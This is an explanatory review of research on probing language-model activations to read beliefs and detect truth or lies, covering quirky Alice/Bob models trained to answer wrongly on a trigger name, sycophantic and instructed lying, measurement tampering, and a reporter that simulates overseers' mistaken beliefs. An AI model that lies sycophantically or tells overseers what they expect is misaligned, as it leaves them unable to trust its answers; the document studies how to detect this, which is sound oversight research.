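*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the test. One of its four datasets adapts Christiano and colleagues' diamond example into short Python programs, in which a robber and a protector act on a vault and three checks then test whether the diamond is there. In the easy, trusted programs, the checks are always right, so they can serve as labels. In the harder ones, some actions make the checks give wrong results. On most of the datasets, the best techniques beat simple baselines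 at telling real diamonds (or their equivalents) from fake ones, but did worse than a probe trained on the true answers. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a function was correct, and the trusted examples were functions of at most four lines. No technique closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and the probe trained on true answers on that dataset.

### The "quirky" models

Mallen and colleagues wanted models that had the right answer but gave a wrong one. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Five sets were on arithmetic, and the rest were on topics such as which hemisphere a city is in or who wrote a book. Every question came with a correct answer and a mistaken one that followed a rule. For addition, the rule counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high, so it counts 37 + 15 = 62 as correct and 37 + 15 = 52 as wrong.

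They then fine-tuned each of eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt included a name, and the models learned to give the correct answer when the name was Alice and the mistaken one when it was Bob.

Next, they ranked the questions by difficulty. An addition problem counted as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger, and a question about a city counted as harder if fewer people lived there. For three of the language tasks, they measured difficulty by how poorly a family of other models did on each question. They labeled the easiest quarter of each set "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

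The main test trained a linear probe only on Alice's easy questions, then applied it to Bob's hard ones. Bob's questions are harder, and the model's output no longer follows the truth. As with the allies in Jayabahu's game, the training labels can't determine whether the probe learns to detect the correct answer or the model's output. A probe that had learned to predict the output would reproduce Bob's mistakes.

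In the middle layers, the probes mostly still predicted the true answer when the name changed to Bob, but in later layers they sometimes predicted the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's easy questions as at its best layer. This rule is usable in practice because it needs no labels from Bob.

### Performance gap recovered

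To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues used a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor and ceiling are both AUROCs graded against the truth. The floor is for a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. A probe with a PGR of 0 tracks the truth no better than Bob does, and a probe with a PGR of 1 tracks it as well as one trained on Alice's correct answers.

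For hard questions, the floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, a gap of 0.34. The best probing method recovered 75 percent of the gap, which puts it at about 0.785. This method runs each question twice, once followed by each possible answer, and reads both activations. An ordinary linear probe on the last token of the prompt recovered 68 percent.

When the probe was trained and tested on questions of every difficulty, so that only the name changed, the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the floor, again 0.53, and the ceiling of 0.89. That gives an AUROC of about 0.85. Adding the shift in difficulty lowered the AUROC by roughly 0.065, and some of that drop came from the lower ceiling on hard questions.

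The average hides a wide spread. The table shows six of the datasets, with the AUROC worked out from the other three columns.

| Hard questions about | Floor | Ceiling | PGR of the best method | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
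| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Regional capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −1.03 | 0.85 |

A high PGR doesn't guarantee a useful probe. In modular addition, where sums start again from zero at 113, the probe recovered 73 percent of the gap but was barely better than guessing, because the ceiling was only 0.60.

The capitals show the opposite problem, a PGR of −1.03 even though the probe had an AUROC of about 0.85. Bob's mistakes about capitals were hard for the models to learn, so the floor was only 0.04 below the ceiling. The probe scored 0.04 below the floor, which makes the PGR about −1. In the questions about authors, the floor and the ceiling both round to 0.64, and dividing by the tiny difference between them gave PGRs between −19.47 and 5.38 for probes trained on Alice's easy questions. To limit this noise, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs first and calculate the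 ratio once, so the overall PGR can be 75 percent despite the negative values.

One dataset, about whether cities had more than 30,000 inhabitants, had to be excluded because sorting its questions by difficulty also sorted them by answer. The easy questions were about the largest cities, so the answer to every one of them was yes.

### Flagging answers instead of correcting them

Mallen and colleagues also tried using activations only to flag cases where the model's answer might be untrustworthy. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far each new case lay from its centre. Bob's hard questions lay further out than Alice's, and this distance separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.95, even though the detector needed no examples of Bob.

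But every prompt the detector had to treat as normal contained the word "Alice", so it could have scored well just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds. For Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse, or no better, on every dataset except modular addition.

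Results on arithmetic remained good, but no detector worked for all models and tasks. Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer population and sentiment questions differently for the two groups of names, but the average AUROC was 0.49 on population and 0.53 on sentiment. The 0.95 is therefore probably too optimistic.

The same objection doesn't apply to the truth probe. Its training prompts all contained "Alice" and its test prompts all contained "Bob", so the name couldn't help separate true from false within either set.

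### Adding steps

Poulis and colleagues used ordinary chat models, without any Alice or Bob, and made their statements harder by adding steps. Their arithmetic statements had one operation ("37 + 15 = 52"), two ("(37 + 15) − 4 = 48") or three ("(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13"). Their statements about cities included single facts, negated facts, pairs of facts and, at the harder end, counts such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder version of the counting statements listed five cities. The counting statements draw on the same knowledge as the single facts, namely which country each city is in.

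In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on examples with one operation did much worse on examples with two and worse still on those with three. Training on the harder two-operation examples did not solve the problem, since the probe's AUROC on three operations stayed below 0.65.

The probe may have failed because the model had not worked out the answers, since it has to judge each equation as it reads it, without writing down any working. When Poulis and colleagues plotted the activations along the probe's direction, true and false equations with three operations overlapped heavily. If the model has no answer for a probe to find, the failure is little evidence about whether probes transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

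The counting tasks allow a cleaner test. A linear probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on new lists of two but had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. Another linear probe, trained on lists of five, reached 0.82 on the same task. The activations therefore contained linearly readable information about whether the statements were true, but the first probe had the wrong weights for it. The fall from nearly 1.0 to 0.82 reflects the harder task, and the further fall to 0.57 comes from training on the easier one. This is direct evidence against the premise that a model stores all its beliefs in the same readable form, at least if the second probe was detecting the model's own view of the statements. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have found task-specific features that only correlate with truth.

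A change in the kind of computation seems to hurt the probe more than the longer sentences that come with longer lists. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of three, four and five cities, nearly all of the drop in performance came with the third city. The model has to keep a count when there are three cities, whereas with two it can simply check whether both are in France.

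In the same experiments, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements, including negated and paired ones. Changing the subject from arithmetic to geography reduced performance less than increasing the number of cities from two to five, although transfer between subjects has its own difficulties.

### Layers and instructions

All these figures come from layer 25 of 32. The choice of layer matters because truth about longer lists of cities became readable about as late as truth about arithmetic, and well after truth about single facts and pairs. This is a problem for Mallen and colleagues' rule of using the earliest layer that works well on easy questions. For single city facts, the rule would mean using a layer around the fourth, long before the model has processed a list of five. A probe that early can even get true and false backwards,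 as the negated sentences showed. The rule worked for the quirky models, whose hard questions had the same wording as the easy ones.

Changing the prompt can also make a probe less accurate. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple city facts, the truth direction with this instruction was almost at right angles to the direction without it. At some layers, a probe trained on statements without the instruction lost much of its accuracy on statements with it, so the prompt needs to stay the same between training and use.

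Instructions also improved some kinds of transfer. When both training and testing included an instruction, the one-operation probe scored 1.0 on the simple city statements and the two-operation probe scored 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor under every instruction and in all four models tested.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two sets of results can be compared by how far each score is above 0.5, the score for guessing. In the quirky models, a probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of about 0.86 on his hard questions, and the probe transferred from Alice's easy questions reached 0.785, so transfer preserved roughly four fifths of the margin above guessing. On the five-city lists, the scores were 0.57 with transfer and 0.82 without it, so transfer preserved about one fifth.

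Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Each quirky model was trained on one task in one format, with correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared. Johnston and colleagues, who repeated the procedure, state that the training included the hard questions. Such training could give easy and hard questions a shared representation that an ordinary model doesn't have. Mallen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural workings, and that their finding may not extend to models that weren't fine-tuned. Their main experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When they updated the whole model instead, the best probe's PGR fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

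"Hard" also means different things in the two experiments. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, a hard addition problem has the same form as an easy one but uses bigger numbers. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment, a hard problem has more steps, and problems about the third city in a list seem to call for a different method.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists several other ways a question can be hard. It may require specialist training, take people longer to answer, or leave them less sure of their answer. Experts may disagree while accepting that an objective answer exists, or they may know a reliable method that is too slow or expensive to use often, such as running an experiment. Hase and colleagues turned these ideas into seven measures, including school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps.

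"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, using methods that included linear classifiers on fixed activations. On hard test questions, easy training usually produced 70 to 100 percent of the improvement over the untrained model that hard training did. Most of this evidence concerns moderate steps, such as from high-school to college science, and there were signs that performance may begin to decline when the difference in difficulty is large enough.

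The most important distinction for judging probes is between questions that are hard for people and questions that are hard for the model. People lack labels for the first kind, and the model may not have the knowledge to answer the second. Reading a model's beliefs is most valuable when a question is hard for people but easy for the model. If researchers test a probe on questions that the model can't answer either, they will blame the probe for errors caused by the model's lack of knowledge.

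The two kinds of difficulty overlap less than one might expect. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for models from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

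P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Difficulty measured this way was only weakly related to human measures of difficulty. For instance, its correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

Kordi and colleagues then divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Improvements shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the original. Because fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes the model, this is only indirect evidence about probes. But it suggests that Hase and colleagues' result depends partly on how they defined difficulty.

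Together, the experiments support transfer to hard questions that are bigger or more obscure versions of the easy ones. They give much less support for transfer to hard questions that require the model to do something different. Working out the effects of a congestion charge on traffic, buses and shops looks more like the second case.

### Every hard question had an answer

Sceptics can object that this evidence doesn't show whether a probe works on questions whose answers can't be checked. The researchers had the answer to every question they called hard. The hemisphere of a small town, for example, may be hard to recall, but anyone can look it up.

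The standard reply is that any experiment would need an answer key, which is a fair response to a demand for impossible evidence. A better reply is that an answer in a researcher's file has no effect on the model's activations, so a probe can't work merely because somebody knows the answer.

Questions with known answers tend to differ from open questions in other ways that might affect a probe. If people have written an answer down, it may be in the model's training data, and recalling a published fact could produce different activations from forming a judgement that nobody has published. Randomly generated sums largely avoid this problem, but they have exact answers, which many policy questions lack. Test sets also tend to leave out questions on which experts disagree, because those have no settled label.

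Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when some questions have no right answer. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements. Ideally, a probe would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the value judgements. One probe was trained only on simple comparisons of numbers, and other methods used no labels.

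Some methods ranked the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but their scores for value judgements were spread almost as widely as those for mathematics. The mathematics accounted for less than 60 percent of the total variance under every such method, where 50 percent would mean no difference in confidence. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is artificial, but a user who gave these probes a question without an answer would have had little warning from the score.

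In one impressive result, the probe trained on comparing numbers used activations from Llama 3.1 70B to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87. With the smaller 8B model, the AUROC was only 0.67. The probe was less reliable when something else was more prominent than truth. For example, on statements by politicians and other public figures, its scores followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even with a prompt about correctness. Canavan and colleagues warn that in an application without labels, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

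The models Mallen and colleagues tested answered truthfully on the questions used for training and untruthfully elsewhere. The paper also describes a case it doesn't test, in which a model uses one untruthful method on every question, such as predicting what its overseers will believe. In that case, a probe trained on checkable questions could fail in the same way as Christiano and colleagues' reporter.

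Researchers could also measure how a probe's score changes as questions get harder and extend the trend beyond the last question they can grade. This works if the decline is gradual. In the counting experiments, the score barely fell at two cities and most of the loss came at three, so someone who had labels only for pairs would have wrongly predicted little loss at three.

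## Does a probe trained in one subject work in another?

People would train a probe for policy questions on labels from subjects such as arithmetic, geography or programming, then use it on traffic or public health. Researchers disagree about how well probes work in a new subject. Some have reported a single truth direction that works across many subjects, while others have found a separate direction for almost every task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both groups are right.

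### Early evidence for a general direction

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell collected true and false statements about several subjects, such as cities and animals, and found that probes trained on some of the subjects could judge statements about another. Marks and Tegmark then showed that linear probes trained on statements about cities could judge statements about translation. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone can't explain this result. More recently, Poulis and colleagues got a similar result with probes trained on one-step arithmetic and tested on simple facts about cities.

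Negation was an early obstacle. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and negated the statements, the probes lost roughly 20 percent of their accuracy. Bürger and colleagues explained such failures in 2024 by finding two directions. The first separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated, while the second reverses their order when they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, which makes it unreliable on negated ones. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can rely on the first direction.

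Liu and colleagues extended this remedy in the same year. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of that work, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly between tasks. On this view, the model has a general truth direction, and a probe fails to find it only when its training data are too narrow.

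### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and mathematical word problems. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question, and a linear probe used the activation at the end of the answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

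Probes moved fairly well between three sets of general-knowledge questions. Transfer to and from biology and mathematics was poor.

To see why, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then checked which of the activation's 3,584 numbers each probe still used. Most pairs shared less than 15 percent of these numbers.

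In the experiment most relevant to policy questions, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each task in turn. Performance dropped substantially in every case. A poor choice of weights might have been the cause, so they used labels from the seventh task to train a new probe whose direction had to be a weighted sum of the directions of the other six probes. It still did worse than a probe trained freely on the seventh task. A more elaborate probe, in which a gate chose among 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

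"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports angles much closer to 90 degrees. It compares directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions in five models and finds no cosine above 0.31 and most below 0.17 in size.

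The two groups also trained their probes for different tasks. Marks and Tegmark's probes classified other people's statements as true or false, whereas Azizian and colleagues' probes predicted the model's own mistakes. Much of the code probes' apparent skill at predicting mistakes came from recognising hard problems. A biology question might be hard for a model because it involves a rare protein, and a word problem may be hard for quite different reasons. Azizian and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence against a universal error detector than against a universal truth direction.

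### Changes of wording

A fixed probe can fail on new data because its weights don't suit that data, or because true and false statements no longer separate in the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested for the second problem. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, so its weights always suited the kind of text it was tested on.

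On simple facts, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the score fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Scores also fell on three harder datasets and in most of the ten models, and they fell fastest for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest. The probes were better at separating true from false statements when the model had judged the original wording correctly, but scores on those statements fell about as quickly when the wording changed.

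Negation barely reduced the performance of the retrained non-linear probes. This fits Bürger and colleagues' explanation that the information is still present after negation and only the old weights fail. Translation reduced performance more, even though the model predicted the translated sentences at least as well as the originals.

These results partly reflect how well a model can read the altered text. With enough typos, it may be unable to work out what a sentence claims, and then it has no view for a probe to find. Haller and colleagues concede that many of their alterations are artificial. But the results limit what better training data can achieve, because no choice of probe weights can recover a distinction that has disappeared from the activations. The results also differed widely between subjects. Sociology and marketing held up well, but high-school world history did not. A subject's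 familiarity to the model, judged by how predictable its text was, did not explain the difference.

### Predicting accuracy from trivia questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether its answer would be right. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for trivia questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. They then applied this direction to other kinds of question.

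The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The text-based predictor used only a numerical summary of the question from a separate model, so it had no access to the activations of the model that would answer.

| Questions about | Trivia-trained direction | Text-based predictor | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
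| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text-based predictor did slightly better than the direction on trivia for most models, but it lost its advantage when the questions changed. The activations therefore contained something that carried over to new questions better than topic and wording did.

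The direction learned from trivia scored near chance on word problems at every training set size. On the other tasks, about 2,560 trivia questions were enough to match the full training set. Probes trained on word problems did reasonably well, so the activations contained some information about success that the trivia direction missed.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe this as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness, but their table shows that the direction worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The difficulty seems to begin when a problem takes several steps, as it did in the experiments that lengthened lists of cities.

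Their direction may measure confidence, or how familiar the question is. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" nearly always lay towards its low end. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, found that a probe for whether an entity was real or invented transferred across subjects, and suggests that familiarity transfers better than truthfulness. If so, a probe trained to predict correct answers could transfer between factual subjects by detecting well-known names. Any large model is familiar with traffic policy, but that doesn't make its forecasts about it correct.

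### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer over a wider range of statements. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as the transitivity of implication
- fictional, such as facts about *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, about behaviour that most people would call right or wrong

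In one study, each statement was placed in the assistant's side of a conversation with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the activations were averaged over the words of the reply. Linear probes at layer 33 had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind they had trained on. They also transferred well among the five kinds of statement. For example, the AUROC was 0.99 when probes trained on definitional statements were tested on empirical ones.

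For the ethical statements, Ying and colleagues chose behaviour on which people generally agree, so these statements have accepted labels. A probe's success on them is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a disputed policy question, such as whether a congestion charge is fair.

They then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Llama changed its answer to suit the user in 8.5 percent of cases, and they counted these changed answers as lies. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the user prefer the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both conditions, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

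For expectation-inverted lying, the model received instructions to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement violates those instructions, so Ying and colleagues counted it as the lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. The sycophancy result is especially relevant to reading beliefs, because the label depends on whether the model has departed from its earlier answer. In the inverted set, a perfect detector of literal truth would score near 0 and a perfect detector of broken expectations would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 means the probe tracked neither. A probe trained on the inverted set scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, which suggests it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

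Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains, including both kinds of lying and several existing tests of deception. It did well on every domain, roughly matching the best probe for each. The test examples were new, but the probe had been trained on labeled examples from every domain in the test.

### How general and specific directions can coexist

Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions. Some work in every domain, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained in one domain picks up a mix of these directions, and how well it transfers to other domains depends on the mix.

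A made-up example shows how a probe can transfer poorly even when a general direction exists. Suppose only two numbers in an activation matter. For geography, they are (1, 3) when a statement is true and (−1, −3) when it is false. For medicine, the first number is still 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but the second is 3 or −3 at random.

A linear probe trained on geography will weight the two numbers in the ratio 1 to 3, because both are informative there and the second varies more. On medicine, it gives true statements a score of 10 or −8 and false ones a score of 8 or −10. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe with weights (1, 0) would have an AUROC of 1.0 in both subjects. Logistic regression on the two subjects together would find that probe, but the geography data alone don't show that the second number should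 be ignored.

To look for these directions in Llama, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this several times, which produced a series of general directions at right angles to one another. The first classified 85 percent of logical statements correctly and did better on the other domains, reaching 100 percent on a test about insider trading. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in the others.

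Ying and colleagues also erased the information that separates true from false in one domain, then retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes still worked in their own domains, but now transferred to some domains and not others. When the researchers fitted a mathematical model to all the results, it gave the most weight to groups of directions shared by three to six domains.

This account can fit almost any pattern of transfer, because it attributes success to a general direction and failure to a specific one. It therefore explains why earlier papers disagreed, but it doesn't predict whether a model will use the same directions for policy questions as for any of the tested domains.

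### The Mahalanobis cosine

Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate link between the angle between two probes and how well one transferred to the other's task. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure because it treats all dimensions of the activation equally. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but in these datasets nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100. Two probes' weights can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions with little effect on their scores.

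Their alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine. For a probe with weights a from one domain and a probe with weights b from the target domain, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the target domain, a table of how much each activation value varies and how much each pair of values varies together. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on every test statement in the target domain.

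For example, if each activation has three numbers, two probes might have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. But if the first number has a variance of 100 in the target data, the other two each have a variance of 1, and none of them are correlated, the Mahalanobis cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92. Both probes give the same weight to the number that varies most, so they rank the statements in nearly the same way.

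Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. The small cosines in Azizian and colleagues' work and in *Correctness Is a Direction* are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate representations of truth. Azizian and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they left out a task, which is still evidence for separate representations because it doesn't depend on how angles are measured.

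The 0.98 is less surprising given that the target domain's own probe ranks that domain's statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also rank them well. Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires the target domain's probe, which has to be trained on labels from that domain. Anyone with those labels could test the transferred probe directly. The Mahalanobis cosine can therefore explain why a probe transferred, but it can't show that a probe works on policy questions, because there are no labels to train the second probe.

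Researchers can compare two probes without labels, though this is a weaker check than measuring their accuracy against known answers. A researcher could train one probe on geography and another on logic, then correlate their scores on unlabelled statements about policy. A low correlation would show that at least one probe doesn't track truth well on those statements. A high correlation would be harder to interpret, because both probes could be making the same mistakes.

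### Steering and post-training

If a direction helps the model produce true answers, pushing activations along it should change those answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how the intervention changed the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

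Pushing along the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent because it made the wrong answer more likely by a larger factor than the correct one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small. Most of the specific directions also came from factual datasets, which gave them an advantage on factual questions. Still, the result fits their suggestion that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a single direction. If so, a new domain with its own specific direction might contribute nothing to the sum.

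The directions also change during post-training, which turns a base model that has learned only to predict text into a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily.

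A transfer test therefore applies to one version of a model. If a developer retrains the model, perhaps to make it more agreeable, the result may no longer hold. Researchers can repeat the test in any domain that has labels, but policy questions have none, so researchers couldn't tell whether the directions for those questions had changed.

### An early warning from GENIES

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was a large test of whether oversight can be extended from subjects that people can check to subjects they can't. It studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, using 69 pairs of training and test sets that the team built. In some pairs, the training and test sets covered distant subjects. Others were designed to expose models that had learned the wrong thing.

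Training appeared to transfer very well between distant subjects. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge Python programming tasks was 84 percent accurate on questions about US history, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. But the trained models failed many of the tests designed to mislead them. For example, when an instruction offered the responder $100 to disobey, they tended to prefer the disobedient response.

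Clymer and colleagues suspected that the models were selecting responses that resembled the internet text they were first trained on. They compared the trained LLaMA model with a rule that always picks the response that is more predictable to the original, untuned model. The trained model's choice matched the rule's on 70 percent of test examples and the correct answer on 66 percent. In ordinary subjects, the more predictable response is usually also the right one, so a model trained on programming can do well on history without having learned to recognise good answers.

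Methods that read activations directly did somewhat better but had similar trouble. Clymer and colleagues combined the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark. The best method, which uses a direction in the activations much as a linear probe does, was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15. Larger models transferred better between ordinary subjects but did not improve on average on the traps.

These were 2023 models trained to judge instruction-following, so the figures don't carry over to truth probes in current models, but successful transfer is hard to interpret there too. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for lies in a small Qwen model transferred between three subjects with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations of training and test subject, but warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template that all the lies shared. This objection applies less to Ying and colleagues'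 statements. Four of the five kinds followed the same request for a fact, but the ethical statements had a different format and transfer still worked.

A probe might also detect which character, or persona, the model is playing. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that behaviour transfers between settings through personas, and that probes aimed at them may therefore generalise better. A probe that detected a truthful persona could work across many subjects, but it would detect how the assistant was behaving rather than what the model believes about a particular claim.

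### What joint training can promise for an unlabelled subject

A developer could respond to these problems with joint training, which means gathering labels from every checkable subject and training one probe on all of them. In the made-up example, this removes the misleading second number, and in practice varied data seem to help. Liu and colleagues got better transfer from training on 40 datasets than on a single one, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their broad trivia set produced a direction that transferred better than those from their narrower sets.

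Training a probe on several subjects helps more when the target subject is one of them. Ying and colleagues' joint probe worked on every domain, but it had labels from all of them. Azizian and colleagues' probe, trained on all seven of their tasks, performed nearly as well as the specialised probes, and the large losses appeared only when they left the target task out. The two papers are consistent on this point. For policy questions, the target subject is always missing from the training data.

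A cautious user could demand a higher score before accepting an answer. Azizian and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. They trained on six tasks and aimed to accept at most 30 percent of the wrong answers on the seventh. With the ordinary threshold, the probe accepted 34 percent of wrong answers and 52 percent of correct ones on average. With a version of the method designed for new tasks, it accepted only 9 percent of wrong answers, but also only 24 percent of correct ones. At these average rates, if half of a model's answers were correct, about 60 percent of accepted answers would be correct with the ordinary threshold and 73 percent with the stricter one.

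The guarantee also assumes that the new task resembles the earlier ones in the way that a random draw would. Even then, the number of subjects limits how much anyone can conclude. Suppose that a probe passes a leave-one-out test in each of k subjects, and treat these tests as independent. At the usual 95 percent level, the results would be compatible with a failure rate among further subjects of up to

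1 − 0.05^(1/k)

That is 35 percent for seven subjects and 7 percent for forty. Thousands of extra statements about the same seven subjects would not lower the 35 percent. Policy isn't a random draw from the checkable subjects, so even the 7 percent is too optimistic by an unknown amount.

Adding training subjects helps most when they separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. If the true statements in every training subject are also the ones that most published sources endorse, a probe can learn to detect endorsement instead and still pass every leave-one-out test. Adding another subject with the same property would not help. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy set was valuable because it separated the model's own answer from the answer that would please the user. A probe meant for traffic policy would need training cases in which the prevailing published view was wrong and the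 model had enough information to show that it was wrong.

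## Does a successful probe read what the model believes?

A probe can classify statements correctly in every tested subject and still be reading something other than the model's belief, such as what most informed people would say. In those subjects, what informed people would say nearly always matches both the truth and the model's belief. A high score therefore does little to support premise 2, that the probe succeeds because it reads the belief.

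### The direct reporter and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that the same training could produce. A direct reporter, which they call a direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct reporter finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the planned actions and the camera footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

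The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If people make mistakes in the training cases, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

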